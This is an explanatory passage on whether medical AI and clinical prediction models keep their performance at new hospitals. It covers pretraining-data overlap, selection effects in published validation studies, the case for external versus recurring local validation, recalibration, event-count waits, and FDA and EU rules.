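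Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, also held the design fixed. They trained small networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford. With only a classifier trained on top, a network pretrained on everyday photographs had an external AUC of 0.82, and one pretrained on unlabeled chest X-rays had 0.87. Retraining the last part of each network narrowed the difference, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.88. The network pretrained on X-rays did better at the new hospital, but its performance did not necessarily drop less, since it may also have done better on NIH X-rays. The team had no records of repeated runs, so it does not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

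A model trained on Spanish X-rays and reports was tested on matching images to their reports in an American collection. It found the right report among its top ten choices for about 0.2% of images, compared with 0.15% for guessing. The model did hardly better on Spanish data, where it succeeded for about 0.25% of images, against 0.07% for guessing, so its low American score is weak evidence of a failure to generalize. Many reports in these collections are also near duplicates, so the test often counts a sensible match as an error.

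Bouaziz and colleagues left one model out of the American comparison because its developers had already used that collection for pretraining. This problem will become more common because foundation models learn from so many public datasets. The underlying network can be pretrained on data from a hospital that was not used to train the final classifier, in which case a test at that hospital is not really external. Verifying a claim that a foundation model "generalizes to unseen hospitals" therefore requires checking the list of pretraining data as well as the list of training hospitals.

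*MMBU* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret biomedical images and text, found that performance was inconsistent across datasets, even for larger models and those adapted to medicine.

The general-purpose models that the public uses are even harder to assess. In June 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) announced the results of a *Nature Medicine* stress test of models including GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on medical problems that combine images and text. He said "They're not ready", citing faulty reasoning, inappropriate shortcuts and invented information.

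Those versions are now old. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a later comparison, also in *Nature Medicine*, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each beat two specialized clinical products on every evaluation, including real questions from doctors. The developers of all three models have released stronger ones since. The comparison didn't test the models on the same diagnostic task at several hospitals, so it doesn't establish whether the weaknesses found in the stress test remain or how performance would vary between sites.

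The generalization gap is hard to define for such models because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which hospitals are internal and which are external. They can still run a fixed version of a model with a fixed prompt on patients from many hospitals and report how much the results differ.

### Why averages over published studies can mislead

The typical loss of about 0.06 comes from studies that researchers chose to run and publish. Fewer than half of the fetal ultrasound studies included an external test, and teams that expected a bad result had little reason to arrange one. This selection makes published losses smaller than the true losses.

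Other practices make the measured loss too large. Suppose a team trains ten equally good models and publishes the one with the highest AUC on its internal test set. If the standard error of each AUC is 0.02 and the errors are independent, the chosen model will look about 0.03 better than it is. An external test would then show a loss of about 0.03 even at a hospital identical to the first. The effect is smaller in practice because the ten models share the same test patients, which makes their errors correlated, but the resulting loss still counts as a failure to generalize even though neither the patients nor the machines have changed.

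The studies in a review are also not fully independent, because many use the same data. Of the 78 fetal ultrasound studies, 44 used some version of one public dataset of about 12,400 images from two hospitals. If those images are unusually clear, the internal results of all 44 studies overstate performance. Chest X-ray research has the same weakness, since many studies use the NIH and Stanford collections.

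The average losses in performance include the effects of differences in labels, which are not losses in skill. The sepsis model was tested against a different definition of the disease, and the children's X-rays had fewer readers than the adults'. The averages also include the effects of changes in case mix, which the previous section separated from the model's own errors. Few of the studies included in the averages adjust for either labels or case mix.

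Finally, reviews can only combine the measures that studies report, often the AUC, so they can miss threshold failures like those of the imported COVID-19 models.

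## Is external validation enough, or must every hospital test for itself?

External validation can't tell a hospital how well a model will work on its own patients. Some researchers therefore want every hospital to test a model locally before using it and to keep testing it afterwards, and a few would drop external validation altogether. There are good reasons to test locally, but many hospitals see too few cases to rely on their results alone, and they usually have to choose a product before they can test it.

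### Why no model stays validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can show once and for all that a prediction model is valid, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. In the ovarian cancer study described earlier, average patient age at the nine largest centers ranged from 43 to 56. Measurements differ most when an input is a doctor's opinion. For example, the Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, requires the doctor to judge whether any other diagnosis is less likely than a clot. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, doctors' agreement on that judgment was only 0.50.

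EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk between 2001 and 2011. Its predicted mortality rose while actual mortality fell, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths dropped from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a team that checked only the AUC would have missed this. Patients were getting older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which raised their predicted risk, but surgery and the care around it were also improving. If a hospital had corrected the model at the start by multiplying every risk by 0.73, its predictions would still have averaged about 5.6% by the end, twice the actual rate of 2.8%.

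Van Calster and colleagues want more external tests. They would find good results from tens of varied hospitals reassuring, though no guarantee, and they recommend a local test before a hospital starts using a model. But they object to journals requiring an external test in every paper about a new model, because a team may then report results only from a hospital where the model happened to do well.

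### Does a model have to work anywhere else?

Futoma and colleagues question whether a model should have to work everywhere. They see a trade-off between that and performing well at one hospital, because local practice is often highly predictive. For example, many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment. A model that predicts death there is largely predicting that decision, which depends on the patient's wishes and the hospital's habits. They make an exception for models that researchers use to study a disease, such as one that looks for early signs of a dangerous immune reaction in COVID-19. The output of such a model shouldn't depend on which machine took the measurements.

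In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model before using it and repeat the test at intervals, as software companies do with their own models. They say that researchers choose external datasets for convenience, so the patients rarely match those at the hospitals that will buy the model. They add that a model's usefulness depends on what staff do with its output, which varies between hospitals. They question how a model that predicts readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients and care differ so much. A longer preprint, *All models are local* (2023), adds that external validation "may not even be necessary", especially for models whose inputs describe how a hospital delivers care.

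These arguments show that passing one or two external tests doesn't make a model safe everywhere, which few statisticians would dispute, but they don't show that the tests are useless. The readmission example also applies less well to imaging. A broken hip looks much the same in Durham and Mumbai, so if a fracture detector works in only one of them, its developers should find out why. Futoma and colleagues accept that broad generalization may be feasible in some imaging tasks, such as detecting diabetic eye disease.

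### What a hospital can't learn from its own patients

A local test comes too late to help a hospital decide which products to consider. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers publish 10,000 new prediction models a year. No hospital can connect more than a handful to its records for a trial, and it may already have signed a contract by the time the trial starts. Results from other hospitals are the only practical way to narrow the list. *Toward real‐world deployment of machine learning for health care* (Yuan, 2024) puts external validation first, followed by monitoring at the hospital that will use the model and then randomized trials.

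A model can also pass a local test by relying on a temporary cue. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used different makes of portable scanner, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A model that used the scanner make to predict pneumonia would score better on every local test until the hospital replaced the machines. A test at a hospital with a different arrangement could reveal the problem before then. Recurring local tests would eventually detect it too, but only after the model had produced wrong predictions for some patients.

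Neither external nor local testing reliably catches a prediction that is accurate but unsafe to act on. Futoma and colleagues mention a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because they received more intensive care. A model trained on such records gives people with asthma a low risk. That prediction is correct at any hospital that treats them intensively, so the model could pass both kinds of test. But if doctors sent these patients home because of the low score, the patients would lose the care that had made the score correct. To find this problem, someone has to examine what the model has learned as well as how well it performs.

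### How long does it take to collect 100 events?

The usual rule of thumb calls for at least 100 patients with the event. If a hospital sees *N* relevant patients a year and a share φ of them have the event, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{100}{N\varphi}$$

The table applies this to event rates that Van Calster and colleagues report.

| Event | Share of patients | Patients needed | Wait at 200 a year | Wait at 1,000 a year | Wait at 5,000 a year |
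|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death after heart surgery | 2.8% | 3,571 | 18 years | 3.6 years | 9 months |
| Kidney injury in hospital | 6.2% | 1,613 | 8 years | 19 months | 4 months |
| Malignant ovarian tumor, general center | 10% | 1,000 | 5 years | 1 year | 10 weeks |
| Malignant ovarian tumor, cancer center | 26% | 385 | 23 months | 5 months | 4 weeks |

The hospital must also wait for the outcomes, which adds a month for a model that predicts death within 30 days and ten years for one that predicts ten-year heart disease risk.

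Old records shorten the wait if they contain all the model's inputs. But a unit that performs 200 heart operations a year would need 18 years of records to reach 100 deaths, and EuroSCORE's ratio of observed to expected deaths halved in about ten years. A test on those records would show the model's average performance under past conditions rather than its performance under current ones.

Smaller tests can still catch large errors. Suppose a hospital has recorded 25 deaths where the model predicted 68, the ratio EuroSCORE had reached by 2011. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths runs from about 0.25 to 0.54, so the model clearly overestimates risk. If the model had predicted 30 deaths instead, the interval would run from about 0.57 to 1.23, and the hospital couldn't tell whether anything was wrong.

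Youssef and colleagues reply in the preprint that a little local data can be enough to adapt a model. They cite a model for predicting patients' deterioration that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first weeks of the pandemic. This example is less encouraging for a heart surgery unit with six deaths a year, which has far fewer outcomes to learn from than a hospital full of COVID-19 patients. They also reject skipping the local test when a model has worked at a similar hospital. They argue that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two hospitals are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines.

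A small hospital can instead combine its own results with those from other hospitals. In the earlier example, two-thirds of the weight went to the average across hospitals, which comes from external tests. Without those tests, small hospitals like that one would lose most of their evidence.

Staff are scarce too. Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* that adapting models to a hospital often takes expensive teams of experts, who repeat work others have already done. They want shared, automated tools. Such tools would reduce the labor but wouldn't supply more cases.

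### Running a local test

A hospital can start by running the unchanged model on past patients. If the results are acceptable, the next step is a silent run, in which the model scores current patients but doctors don't see the scores, and the hospital later compares them with the patients' outcomes. A silent run can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as a blood test whose result arrives after the model has made its prediction, or a laboratory that reports in different units. The review *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a silent run as an intermediate step for checking performance, the quality of incoming data and whether the model fits into daily work.

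The silent run also shows how many alerts a threshold would produce and how many cases it would miss. With 100 cases and a sensitivity of 85%, the confidence interval extends about 7 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to notice a failure like the one at Portsmouth, where imported COVID-19 models detected only 67% of cases.

Youssef and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on the data from the silent run. Fine-tuning creates a new model, and testing it on the same patients would make it look better than it is. The hospital needs a second group of patients to test it on, which could double the waits in the table.

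They also claim that local validation can measure usefulness, including how staff respond to the model. A silent run can't measure this because staff never see the model's output. To find out whether patients benefit, the hospital has to let doctors use the model and compare their patients with similar patients treated without it, ideally in a randomized trial.

Once doctors are using the model, the hospital can monitor some things without waiting for outcomes. If callbacks tripled as they did after the mammography software upgrade, say from 13 to 39 per 100 women, the increase would be obvious within the first few hundred examinations. A steady callback rate is weaker evidence, because the model could be flagging the same number of women but the wrong ones.

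Monitoring outcomes becomes harder if the model works. Suppose it flags 100 patients who each have a 30% risk, and doctors give them a treatment that halves it. Only 15 have the event, so the model seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital then recalibrates the prediction to 15% and treats only patients above 20%, later patients like these will go untreated and their risk will be 30% again. Van Calster and colleagues describe the problem, which is that nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment. The silent run avoids this problem, so its results are worth keeping as a baseline. After that, the hospital needs to record which patients it treated because of the model.

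### When is recalibration enough?

Recalibration is usually enough when the model still ranks patients well and its errors follow a simple pattern. The kidney injury models described earlier kept ranking patients about as well as before while their predicted risks drifted too high, so a new intercept every year or two might have corrected most of the problem. An intercept is also the easiest correction to make, because it is a single number that a hospital can estimate roughly from a few dozen events.

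| Result of the local test | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Good ranking, risks too high or too low throughout | New intercept |
| Good ranking, risks too extreme | New intercept and slope |
| Good ranking, too many missed cases or false alarms | New threshold |
| Poor ranking | Check the incoming data and labels, then retrain or reject the model |
| Good results overall, poor results in one group | Correct that group separately, or don't use the model for it |

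A model's predictions can match the total number of events at a hospital and still be wrong on individual wards. If a model predicts a 10% risk for 1,000 patients on each of two wards, and the actual risks are 5% and 15%, it predicts 200 events and 200 occur. The hospital's overall ratio of actual to predicted events is 1, even though the model is wrong on both wards. Yuan describes a framework that adjusts thresholds for affected groups and recalibrates the model's output. This requires enough events in each group, so small numbers are again a problem.

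A low AUC may only mean that the hospital's patients are more alike, and the model-based AUC helps to check this. If the model itself ranks patients poorly, recalibration can't fix the ranking.

### What journals and regulators ask for

Two guidelines cover published research. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist of what a paper about a prediction model should report, including how performance differed between hospitals if the researchers examined this. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge whether a study is biased and whether its patients, inputs and outcomes match the intended use. Neither is legally binding or requires a hospital to run its own test.

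In the United States, companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most medical devices that use AI. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what companies should submit. It is a non-binding draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

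In the draft, FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. It says a single test site is generally not enough and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". It also asks for separate results by site and by equipment, and warns that models can learn features of a particular scanner or hospital that have little to do with the patient's condition.

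Three sites are much better than one, but they can't show how much performance varies across the country. In the earlier example with an average AUC of 0.80, the prediction interval from ten hospitals was 0.66 to 0.89. With three similar hospitals, the same formula gives about 0.04 to 1.00, which is too wide to predict much about the next hospital. A product could meet this recommendation and still need a local test.

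The draft is less demanding about monitoring after a device is sold. FDA says companies should generally have a plan for monitoring performance, but it usually doesn't require them to submit one under the 510(k) procedure, which covers devices similar to one already on the market. Most AI devices go through this procedure. For new types of device and those with the highest risks, the agency may make monitoring a condition of authorization.

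Companies also need a lawful way to update a model once monitoring has found a problem. FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a company describes changes in advance so that it can make them later without a new application. Recalibration for individual hospitals could be one such change. A hospital that wants to adjust a product itself may be able to choose only among thresholds the company provides.

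RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate law for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. Gottlieb thinks the government should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Such a law would matter most for the approach Futoma and colleagues favor, in which each hospital trains a model on its own data.

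The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires companies to provide clinical evidence and to keep collecting data after sale, but it sets no minimum number of test hospitals. The regulation lets hospitals make devices for their own use under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Companies must take account of the geographical setting where they intend the system to be used when they choose training and test data, and hospitals must monitor the system according to the company's instructions. These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The Act set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

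### How many hospitals test locally?

Many US hospitals reported some local testing even before these rules took shape. Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey in *Health Affairs* and found that about two-thirds of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test, which supports the worry about small hospitals. The figures are self-reported and don't show how many events each check involved or whether anyone repeated it.

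Hospitals could share some of this work. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate devices after installation. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged buyers to decide how they will detect a failure and who has the authority to take a device offline.
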